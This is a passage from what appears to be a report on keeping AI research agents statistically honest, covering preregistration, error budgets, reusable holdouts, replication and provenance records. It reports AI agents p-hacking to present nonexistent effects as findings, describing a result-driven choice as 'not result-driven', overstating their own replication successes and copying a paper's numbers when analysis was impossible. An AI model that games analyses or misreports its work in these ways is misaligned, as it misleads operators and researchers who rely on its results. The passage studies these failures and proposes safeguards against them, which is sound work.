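When there is no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate comes out negative 95% of the time. Five independent tests all come out negative with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. So an agent that runs five such tests will find at least one "significant" result 23% of the time.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with Ioannidis's formula, that 10% of hypotheses are true and power is 0.8. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 204 of the 900 false ones pass, so only about 28% of the positive findings are true. The share was 64% with one analysis per hypothesis, and it falls to 18% with ten and 12% with twenty.

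These figures don't account for the extra chances that repeated attempts give a true effect to show up, which could raise the 28% to 33% at most. They also treat the five analyses as independent, but analyses of the same data tend to agree, so five of them produce fewer false positives than five independent tests would, although agents usually run more than five.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current models report effects that don't exist. They simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, gave agents the data for 2,000 participants, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose among nine outcomes at two dates, restrict the sample and decide what to control for. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol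 88% and the weaker GPT-6-Luna 98%. Reaching 54% by chance would take about 15 independent tries, and reaching 98% would take about 76.

The tests themselves worked. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that agents had written for this kind of trial and ran them on new data with no effect, the programs reported an effect only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The fault lay in how the agents chose the analysis, so a reviewer who read the code would have found nothing wrong with it.

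Agents can't reliably correct for this themselves. Some adjusted for the number of tests they had run, but they had looked at the data before deciding which tests to run and therefore which to count. In another task, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It described its additional regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

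### What registration changed in human science

Medicine adopted registration before psychology did, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

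Of the explanations Kaplan and Irvin evaluated, registration had the strongest association with the decline. According to The BMJ (2015), they also found that publication bias did not explain it, since researchers had published 88% of the trials. But nobody assigned trials to register or not, and the registry opened in 2000, the year that divides the two groups, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed. For instance, standard treatment may have improved, leaving less for a new drug to add.

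*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared standard psychology papers with registered reports from the same period. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the 152 standard papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports.

The 96% is suspiciously high even without the comparison. If every hypothesis had been true, tests with a power of 0.8 would have confirmed only 80% of them. Unless the average power was extraordinarily high, some negative results must have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones. It is harder to say how much of the difference registered reports caused, because researchers may choose that format for hypotheses they doubt, such as someone else's surprising finding. Scheel and colleagues say that less publication bias or fewer false positives plausibly contributed to the difference, but they don't claim to have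 proved it.

A paper's claim of preregistration also needs checking. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings from four laboratories had replicated at a high rate, which they credited to preregistration and other practices. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because the authors had wrongly stated that they had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim. Some of them were leading advocates of preregistration. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's statement that it followed a plan when software can compare the plan with the analysis.

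### A plan that software enforces

The plan has to settle everything that the agent could otherwise adjust after seeing results. Agent A could have filed this one for its training trick:

| What to freeze | Agent A's entry | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on easy examples first raises accuracy | Presenting an unexpected result as the prediction |
| Metric and test | Difference in mean accuracy, tested at the 5% level | Switching to a measure that happened to improve |
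| Data split | One final score per run, on the full test set | Reporting only the subset where the trick worked |
| Seeds | 20 per method, which the store draws after filing | Picking lucky seeds |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 40 completed runs | Adding runs until the difference is significant |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash, each listed and replaced | Dropping low scores as outliers |

The rest of the procedure keeps the agent to the plan:

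1. The store time-stamps the plan and locks it.
2. A separate process, which the agent can't edit, runs the final analysis and applies the decision rule.
3. The software logs every run, including pilots, crashes and runs that the agent abandoned.
4. The store labels any deviation, with the reason for it, and treats the result of an analysis the agent changed after seeing data as exploratory.

Some recent projects already enforce parts of this. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment will not run unless the plan is byte-for-byte identical to the version in the code repository. The plan states in advance what would count as support for each hypothesis and commits the project to reporting a null result as prominently as a positive one. Nobody may repeat a run with a valid outcome to get a better one. Repeating a run that broke down requires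 a logged deviation.

The Brain Researcher platform applies a similar rule to agents that analyse brain scans. According to *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), the platform freezes the question, the quantity to estimate, the permitted inputs and the decision rule before it scores any follow-up data. An agent can use earlier evidence to choose a follow-up study, but not to change one already under evaluation. The platform keeps technical failures and excluded cases in the record, so they still count when someone calculates a success rate.

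Researchers who fix their analysis plan in advance may have to report a result they didn't want. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal features of the language model Gemma, was meant to support a prediction but found the opposite. Its authors had fixed the decision rule beforehand, so they had no room to reinterpret the data. They revised the plan once, and the revision is in the public version history.

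Experiments on language models need a longer plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for behavioural experiments in which the agents are the subjects rather than the researchers. It has entries for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries and the rule for handling refusals. If a model grades the answers, the plan must also name that model and include its prompt. Research agents often run experiments on language models too, so their plans can use the same entries.

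Vaccaro showed how much these details matter by simulating anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number someone has just seen. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

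The template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Vaccaro acknowledges that a researcher can lie about this. The operator of a research loop doesn't have to rely on self-reports, because the software can fill in the pilot history from its own log.

A plan fixed in advance can still be flawed. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents may make subtle errors of inference even on well-defined hypothesis tests. Agent A could also have registered its plan to run each method once and pick the one with the higher score, but registration would not have made the test any better. Somebody has to review the plan as well as enforce it.

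### When the agent runs the experiment first

A timestamp proves when an agent filed its plan, but not that the agent filed it before running the experiment. In a clinical trial, the outcomes don't exist yet when researchers register their plan. But an agent can often run a whole experiment in minutes, find an analysis that works, and then register that analysis. The official run will succeed, and so will a later rerun with the same settings.

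*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for p-hacking in studies that use a language model to classify or judge data. Researchers register the full procedure and a list of eligible model families, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompt to that model in advance.

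Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 a model would label as AI-written, when presumably none were. The other was whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two days, which was true about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next release in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also preregistered their own experiment. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release.

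This defence is partial, because more than a quarter of the false effects in the larger test still carried over. Thomas and colleagues also set a low threshold for a false effect. In the diet task, they counted any rate of at least 53%, although a significance test would have required 59%.

Most research loops can't wait for a new model, but the final test only has to depend on something the agent could not have had when it filed the plan. The store can draw the random seeds afterwards, as in agent A's plan above, or keep part of the data where only the separate process can read it. If A had picked its own seeds, it could have tried a hundred and registered the luckiest pair, but a lucky earlier run gives it no advantage when the store draws 20 new seeds per method.

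A shared store can cause the same problem without any agent cheating. Suppose agent B reads agent A's report of a trick, registers a plan to test it on the same data, and confirms it. B registered the plan before running the test, but its hypothesis came from that data. The plan should therefore list any earlier results from the same data that the agent had read. The store can compile this list from its retrieval log. The final test should use data that did not contribute to those results.

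### Accepting a study before its result exists

An agent can follow its plan and still not report a negative result. If 20 agents each plan and run a test of the same ineffective technique at the 5% significance level, on average one of them will get a false positive. If only positive results reach the store, other agents will find that one supporting study and none of the 19 negative results.

Registered reports solve this by having reviewers decide whether to accept a study before its results are known. In a research loop, the agent submits its plan, and a reviewer decides whether the proposed test could answer the question and detect an effect of a useful size. If the reviewer accepts the plan, the store reserves an entry for the study. The separate process runs the analysis and files the result in that entry, whether or not it supports the hypothesis. If the entry is still empty after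 a set time, a result is missing.

Reviewing the plan before the experiment runs also prevents the reviewer from favouring higher numbers, because there are no results yet. Schmidgall and Moor suspected that the model scoring drafts on AgentRxiv gave higher scores to those that reported higher numbers. If the reviewer notices a missing comparison, the agent can add it before using any computing time.

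Filing every result should bring the publication rate for negative results close to 100%. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, belief in a false claim starts to fall once that rate reaches about 15%. Filing every result also gives the operator a complete count of positive and negative tests, which it needs to estimate the share of hypotheses that are true.

The main drawback of registered reports is that they add a round of review, and review is already scarce. It makes sense to require them for claims that many others will depend on, such as a new baseline, and to use a locked plan with automatic filing for everything else. Automatic filing needs no reviewer and keeps negative results from disappearing.

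### An error budget for the whole loop

Even if every agent registers one analysis and files every result, false positives accumulate with the number of tests. A loop that tests 1,000 useless ideas at the 5% level will produce about 50 false findings. The usual corrections divide the error rate among a fixed number of tests, but the number of tests in a research loop isn't known in advance.

Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, treats the permitted error as a budget. The loop starts with a budget of, say, 0.05. Before each test, it chooses a significance level a for which a/(1 − a) is no larger than the remaining budget. A negative result reduces the budget by a/(1 − a), and a positive result increases it by 0.05.

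Suppose the first two tests use a level of 0.01 and come out negative. Each reduces the budget by about 0.01, leaving 0.03. The third test, also at 0.01, succeeds and raises the budget to 0.08. The larger budget allows a more lenient test, so the loop runs the fourth at 0.03. That test comes out negative, leaving about 0.05.

With these settings, the expected number of false findings is at most 0.05 × (expected total findings + 1). If none of the ideas worked, the loop would produce at most about 0.05 false findings on average, however long it ran. This bound holds only if each test keeps its stated error rate whatever the earlier results were, which fresh data and a locked plan can ensure.

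Without successes, the budget shrinks and the tests become stricter. This helps when a project is running out of good ideas, because a verifier then needs a much lower false-positive rate, as Avestimehr and colleagues showed. But stricter tests miss more true effects. Moving from the 5% to the 1% level reduces the power of a typical test from 80% to about 59%, unless the agent collects more data. An operator should therefore schedule the most promising ideas first. All the agents also have to share one budget, and the store has to deduct each test when the agent files the plan. Otherwise, agents could avoid deductions for failed tests by not reporting them.

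*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on agents that looked for patterns in how other models behave, such as whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false on average, whichever existing search method they used.

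The researchers then let the agents explore with half of their queries and tested the resulting hypotheses with new queries from the other half. They measured the evidence for each hypothesis with an e-value. An e-value is like the money a bettor holds after starting with one dollar and betting repeatedly against the claim that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the bettor's expected total never exceeds a dollar, so a large sum is evidence of an effect. An agent can multiply the e-values from successive batches of data, which isn't valid for the p-values from ordinary significance tests.

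To keep the expected share of false findings below α when an agent may test up to K hypotheses, the procedure accepts the largest group of k findings whose e-values are all at least K/(αk). With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, while five findings need only 40 each. This brought the false share down to roughly the 10% target. It also cost the agents 36% of their true discoveries for the same number of queries. (Madras and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they estimated both figures by testing each pattern again with 100 new queries.)

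The agent has to fix K in advance, and a cautious guess makes every test stricter than necessary. DISCO, a method from Madras and colleagues, instead uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. To keep the guarantee, the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a rough category for the evidence so far, not the target model's answers. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods at the same limit.

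### Reusing the same test data

Collecting fresh data for every test is expensive, so research loops tend to score everything on one benchmark. Agents learn a little about the test data from each score, and after enough scores they can fit their methods to its peculiarities. Locking the plan before an experiment doesn't prevent this, because the agent writes the plan after learning from earlier scores.

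Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a solution in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The agent never sees the test data, called the holdout, and can only ask a program about it. When the agent asks how accurate a method is, the program calculates the accuracy on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which the agent could have calculated itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the agent can't use it to work out the exact holdout figure.

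For example, with a threshold of two points, a method that scores 83% on the training data and 82.5% on the holdout is given a score of 83%. A method that scores 90% and 84% is given a score near 84% and uses part of the budget. Agents can therefore ask a great many questions as long as their methods rarely overfit. In a simulation with random labels, where no method could do better than 50%, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a classifier appear more than 60% accurate. The reusable holdout correctly estimated its accuracy at about 50%.

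The protection works well only with a large holdout. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, a score of 78% has a standard error of nearly two points before the program adds any noise. Agents that read each other's results have to share one budget, because an answer to one agent helps them all.

### Room for exploration

Vaccaro argues that preregistration restricts only what a researcher may present as a confirmed prediction. This is her reply to the common objection that fixed plans prevent the unplanned discoveries that make research worthwhile. An agent can still explore and store what it finds with an "exploratory" label. If a finding looks important, the agent files a plan and tests the finding on new data. Vaccaro's template also allows plans with several stages, if the agent writes the rules for changing course beforehand. One of her examples is a rule to switch to harder questions if accuracy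 in the pilot exceeds 90%.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer limits how many versions somebody tries. Others see little point in preregistering such experiments, but her argument seems even stronger for research agents, which can try hundreds of versions overnight without anyone watching.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite evidence that preregistration can make human researchers' projects longer and more stressful, although researchers recommend it overall. They also note that AI conferences and journals don't require it. For agents, preregistration mostly takes computing time, since they can write a plan in seconds but have to repeat a promising experiment with new seeds or new data.

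Reserving data for the final test is a bigger drawback when nobody can collect more, as with a historical survey. Reserving half reduces the test's power from 80% to about 51%. Gunsilius and colleagues propose an alternative that starts after an agent has finished. It draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It then resets the agent and has it start over on some samples where that analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally and some where it looks less significant. If the agent chooses the same analysis more often on the first group, the method raises the reported p-value accordingly.

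In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed data on fast-food restaurants to see how a higher minimum wage affected employment. It chose its original analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, so the correction multiplied the p-value by 1.72, from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trial without an effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to about 5%.

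Fixing the hypothesis and analysis in advance still works better when possible. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest real effect to the simulated trial, a test fixed beforehand detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis in only 49.5% of cases. With a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%. The correction also required 240 additional agent runs per analysis.

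Some results don't need preregistration. The eleven-dimensional arrangement of 604 spheres on EinsteinArena is valid if the verifier is correct, no matter how many attempts failed before it. Preregistration matters when a result can pass by luck, as in most comparisons between training runs and nearly every claim about why a method works.

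## Deciding which results to replicate, and how

A locked plan limits how often a result passes by luck, but it doesn't catch a bug in the code or a mislabelled test set. Someone has to repeat the work to find those errors. If repeating a result takes about as much computing time as producing it, repeating every result would use about half of the loop's computing time, so the operator has to choose which ones to repeat.

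### What each kind of repeat can find

Unlike a reproduction, a replication changes the code or the data. An agent can rewrite the code from the paper's text, which is called reimplementation, or run the original code on new data, and the two methods reveal different errors.

| Repeat | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Invented numbers, missing files, code that never ran | Bugs in the code; luck, if the seeds stay the same |
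| Reimplementation on the same data | Bugs in the original code, steps missing from the text | Faults in the data, mistakes that both agents make |
| Same code on new data | Luck, methods fitted to one test set | Bugs in the code |

Released code can contain bugs that improve the results, as The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out. If nobody can get the result without that code, the paper may not have captured what made the method work. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

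One example of an error in the calculation itself comes from economics. A 2010 paper reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's external debt passes 60% of its GDP, and governments used it to support austerity. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount that economists who later redid the analysis found missing data and calculation errors. After correcting the errors, they found no trend that held across the OECD countries.

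Reimplementation helps only if the second agent doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose a model habitually rescales data using the average of the whole dataset, including the test set. Two agents running on that model will both leak test data into training, and the second will report that it confirmed the result. Using another developer's model makes a shared mistake less likely, but if the paper describes the leaky procedure, any agent that follows the text will copy it.

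The store should record what the second agent changed, because "replicated" and "reproduced" are ambiguous on their own. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams use "replicability" for an independent repeat under the original setup and "reproducibility" for a repeat with a modified method or new data, which is nearly the reverse of how this report uses the terms.

### When a replication is worth its cost

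A replication pays for itself when

chance that the claim is false × work that will rest on it × detection rate > cost of the replication

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false, the operator expects 50 dependents at 4 GPU-hours each, and a replication would catch a false claim 80% of the time. The expected saving is 0.2 × 200 × 0.8 = 32 GPU-hours. If the replication takes 10 GPU-hours, the operator should run it. For a claim with a 50% chance of being false but only two expected dependents, the expected saving is 0.5 × 8 × 0.8 = 3.2 GPU-hours. That is less than the replication would take, so it makes more sense to label this claim unverified and wait, even though it is more doubtful than the first.

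That decision can become wrong within hours. Each additional dependent, direct or indirect, adds 1.6 hours to the expected saving, so the doubtful claim is worth replicating once the operator expects seven dependents. If each of the two dependents gains three of its own, eight results depend on the claim and the saving is 12.8 hours, although only two results cite it directly. The store's software should therefore redo the calculation whenever it adds a link.

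A replication can save only work that agents haven't done yet. The number of results that already depend on a claim is useful mainly for predicting how many more will, because agents will probably keep building on a claim that many have already used. If the claim fails to replicate, finished work that depends on it still needs correcting, but the computing time it used can't be recovered.

The same sum helps to choose between kinds of repeat. Suppose a rerun of the doubtful code costs 1 GPU-hour but catches only 20% of false claims. For a claim with a 20% chance of being false and ten expected dependents, the rerun saves 1.6 hours, slightly more than it costs, while the full replication saves 6.4 hours and costs 10. With 50 dependents, the rerun's net gain is 7 hours and the replication's is 22. (If people will act on the result outside the loop, as governments did with the debt paper, GPU-hours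 badly understate what is at stake.)

The cost also depends on how much of a paper the agent repeats. One estimate puts the median cost of rerunning a whole paper from the top tier of a machine-learning conference at about $8,900. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead picked the cheapest experiment in each paper that supported its main claim. Its largest budget was 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or $192 at $2 an hour. One experiment doesn't test everything in the paper, but other agents usually rely on only one claim.

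### How many runs a replication needs

Agent A's training trick had a reported gain of two points. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation σ of two points. To detect a gain of d points 80% of the time at the 5% level, the replicating agent needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

runs per method. For a two-point gain that is 16. But in the large replication projects, effects often shrank to half their original size or less, and detecting a one-point gain takes 63 runs per method. An agent that trusts the original figure and does 16 runs has only a 29% chance of detecting a real gain of one point.

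A nonsignificant replication is weak evidence that the original claim is false. Suppose the first report gave a gain of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is significant (p = 0.03), and an equally precise replication gives 1.2 points, which is not (p = 0.18). The two results differ by 0.8 points, which chance could easily produce. Averaging them gives 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.64 (p = 0.01), which is stronger evidence for a gain than the first report alone.

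Averaging the first result with the new runs is unbiased only if nobody selected the first result for being positive. If that result was added to the store because it was statistically significant, it probably overstates the gain, and the operator should rely on the new runs alone.

For a better test, the agent should decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having. Suppose this is one point, and the agent runs each method 63 times, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either side of the estimate. If the new estimate is 1.2, the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.9 and the gain is real. If it is 0.2, the interval ends at 0.9, so any gain is too small to matter. An estimate of 0.5 is compatible with both no gain and a gain worth having, so the store should label the claim undecided until an agent adds more runs under a stopping rule it set beforehand.

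One replication of this size is usually enough. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly fails 10% of true ones. A claim with a 20% chance of being false then has about a 5% chance of being false after it passes. By the rule above, a second replication at the same price is worthwhile only if the operator expects at least 60 further dependents. This threshold assumes that the two replications' errors are independent.

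### How well agents replicate research now

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, about 0.7% of submissions. Agents downloaded the code and data, ran what they could, and compared the output with the papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that, of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the threshold for the 34 papers as "more than two" claims, which is equivalent to more than 40% only for papers with five, six or seven testable claims.

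The scores are low partly because the agents did not complete every experiment. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that the median paper scored 28% to 30%. Excluding experiments that the agents never started, stopped early or lacked the hardware to run raised the median to between 42% and 50%.

Some of the remaining problems clearly came from the papers themselves. One paper described its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Studies that use commercial models are especially vulnerable to this. Angermeir and colleagues (2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and had released materials. Only five were suitable for a reproduction attempt, and none could be fully reproduced.

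Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, organised a much larger effort on the same conference. In 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The agents found real errors, including a flawed theorem and a mismatch between the loss function in one paper's theory and the one in its code, and several authors have begun corrections. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so for each of these, either at least one team was wrong or the teams tested different things.

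Salunkhe and colleagues show most clearly what limits the agents. For each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, they chose one number for the agent to reproduce and set a tolerance and a computing budget. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each run from its logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own verdict. Its grades agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 27% of those where it had to train the model itself. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15%. More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote the method from the text and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, it ran the wrong experiment.

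None of the four agents was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because those cost too much to include, so the best current models may do considerably better. Agents have nearly solved the easier task of rerunning code that is known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues describe CORE-Bench, a benchmark of papers with such code, as effectively saturated. LMR-Bench (2025) tests an intermediate task, in which functions are removed from the code of 23 papers on language models and agents must restore them from the text. This was still difficult for the models of that year.

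Training agents to replicate research also seems to help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Faraday, an agent with only 27 billion parameters, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on. An automated judge scored the work, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both now have successors.

A firm rule about when the agent may stop can also help. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, software checked the files to determine whether a replication was complete, and agents matched all 158 targets across 12 runs. The runs covered only four papers, and repeated runs still differed in how closely the numbers agreed and in how the agent divided each paper into targets.

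### Telling a bad result from a bad replication

When an agent fails to replicate a claim, the fault may lie with the agent, so a failure is weak evidence if the agent often fails on sound claims. Suppose 20% of claims are false and the agent fails on 80% of those. If a 41% success rate meant that it also failed on 59% of sound claims, a failure would raise the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to 25%. If it failed on just 10% of sound claims, a failure would raise that chance to 67%. The 59% is too pessimistic, because some of the 100 papers may have been wrong, but nobody knows how many. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right procedure and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate the agent's mistakes from differences in seeds and hardware, because no human had repeated the same experiments on their machines.

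*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used an agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before publication. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but judged that 68 of those failures needed no action from the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would have taken too long. A store that withdrew every result after a failed rerun would therefore have withdrawn many without good reason. The agent also found something to clarify or repair in 3 of the 48 results it did reproduce.

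Dong and colleagues had authors state in advance which command produces each table or figure, how long it takes, how much the output may vary and which parts nobody else can run. A store can require the same information from research agents, which can supply it in seconds. Agents may use these statements to excuse bad work. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an automated assistant that evaluates authors' NeurIPS checklists, in which unchanged manuscripts got better evaluations after the checklist explanations were rewritten. If an author states that an experiment can't be rerun, the claim should therefore stay unverified and get no credit for the explanation.

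Some replications test a different claim from the original paper's. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems to test a paper about a method for processing long texts. The entry calls this a toy-scale proxy, but a store of results that kept only the verdict would lose that caveat. In another case, the organisers had to withdraw a claimed refutation because the agent had compared running times in different units.

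The replicating agent's own verdict is also unreliable. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, claimed 19 successes, and the auditor confirmed 27 of its runs.

A known result makes a useful control. Before testing A's trick, the agent should reproduce the accuracy of the ordinary baseline. If it can't, the setup is wrong and the run can't be used to judge the trick. If the baseline comes out right and the trick adds nothing, there is good reason to doubt the claim. When successful agents in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues had to rebuild a method, they similarly checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before they used up computing time.

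An agent replicating a result shouldn't see the number it is supposed to confirm. Dong and colleagues cite a social science benchmark in which agents that had the paper sometimes returned its numbers when missing files made the analysis impossible. The operator can remove the main result from the text, leave the baseline figures in, and have separate software compare the agent's result with the original.

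Much of this takes less work to settle before anyone runs anything. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent look for the code behind each result in 100 papers (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). The agent found code for every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers reviewed a sample of 120 problems the agent reported and judged 1.7% of those reports incorrect. If the code for a result is missing, the store can request it from the original agent and avoid a failed rerun.

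### Waiting until a result attracts interest

Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer argue in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) that a scientific community shouldn't replicate everything. They simulated one community that replicates every finding before publication and another that publishes first and replicates only the findings that attract interest. Under a variety of assumptions, the second community gained knowledge with less work, mostly because it didn't replicate findings that nobody cared about.

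In human science, years can pass before much work depends on a finding, which leaves time to replicate it. On AgentRxiv, where agents took about eighty minutes to produce a paper, other papers may already build on a result by the time it attracts interest.

In an invented example, a store receives 1,000 claims, each with a 20% chance of being false. Fifty of the claims have 50 dependents each, and the other 950 have one each. Each dependent takes 4 GPU-hours, which are wasted if the claim is false. A replication takes 10 GPU-hours, catches 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one.

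| Policy | GPU-hours on replication | GPU-hours wasted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate nothing | 0 | 2,760 | 2,760 |
| Replicate everything before use | 10,000 | 552 | 10,552 |
| Replicate at the fifth dependent, but the other 45 finish first | 500 | 2,760 | 3,260 |
| Replicate at the fifth dependent and pause new ones until the result | 500 | 1,320 | 1,820 |

Lewandowsky and Oberauer's main point holds up well, since replicating everything uses by far the most computing time, even when agents reuse results immediately. But waiting to replicate a result until it attracts interest saves computing time over not replicating at all only if the replication finishes before most of the work that depends on the result. If it finishes too late, it uses more computing time than it saves, although the operator still learns which results to withdraw.

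Human science is slow enough that something like this pause happens on its own. A store has to enforce it, which its software can do by refusing to supply a claim as a premise once five other results depend on it, until the replication is finished. The delay can be short, since ten GPU-hours of separate training runs take about an hour on ten GPUs, and the waiting agents can work on something else. The store could also count the searches that return a claim, which would show interest before any agent starts building on it. Shared baselines and data-processing scripts should be checked regardless of interest.

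The pause works because popularity is easy to predict in this example, where every claim that reaches five dependents goes on to reach 50. In a real store, some would stop at six, and the operator would run replications that save almost nothing. The policy also leaves about 190 false claims among the 950 that nobody replicates. These false claims waste 760 GPU-hours, far less than the 9,500 needed to replicate all 950, but any of them could become popular months later if an agent with a new project finds it in a search.

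## Recording what each result rests on

To pause a claim when a fifth result comes to depend on it, a store needs software that can look up which results depend on which. Papers often leave this unclear. If B writes that its paper "builds on recent work on the order of training examples", readers can't tell whether B's result would still hold if A's turned out to be false. A provenance record lists a result's premises in a form that software can follow.

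### One complete record

Suppose B halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. B compared the original and halved rates under both ordinary training and A's method of training on easy examples first, with 63 runs for each of the four combinations. The values below are invented, but the fields are those a later agent or auditor is likely to need.

| Field | Agent B's entry | What it is for |
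|---|---|---|
| Claim | C-412: halving the learning rate adds about one point of accuracy to a strong baseline | States exactly what others may rely on |
| Observed results | Ordinary training: 81.3%, with the change 82.2%. Easy examples first: 81.4%, with the change 82.4% | Keeps the numbers apart from B's reading of them |
| Runs | R-1 to R-252; seeds drawn by the store; no exclusions | Leads from each number to its log |
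| Code | Commit 9f3c2e1, with the versions of all libraries | Lets others rerun it and find results that share a bug |
| Data | Dataset version 2.1, checksum a71b04, full test set | Shows whether a later correction to the data matters |
| Agent and model | Agent B; model snapshot of 14 September 2026; prompt version 12 | Finds everything that one faulty model or prompt produced |
| Plan | P-398, filed before the first run | Separates a planned test from exploration |
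| Sources read | Search for "improve training accuracy"; seven claims opened, including A's claim, C-371 | Shows what could have influenced B |
| Premises used | Support set 1: runs R-1 to R-126 (easy examples first) and C-371. Support set 2: runs R-127 to R-252 (ordinary training) | Shows whether the claim survives if a premise fails |
| Checks passed | Numbers match the logs (checker version 3.1). Not yet done: comparison of code and text, rerun, replication | Tells others how far to trust the claim |

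Support set 1 needs A's claim because only A's report makes "easy examples first" a strong baseline. Support set 2 doesn't need A's claim.

The record also contains evidence against the two-point gain that A reported. Ordinary training scored 81.3% and A's method scored 81.4%. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, 63 runs of each put the true difference between about −0.6 and 0.8 points, which rules out A's figure. B may not have noticed this, and an agent that read only B's claim would not see it.

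The entries for code and data identify exact contents because the contents can change while the name stays the same. A commit is one saved version of the code. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. The checker needs a version number too, so that if it turns out to be faulty, as it did in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, a search can find all the claims it passed.

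### PROV and nanopublications

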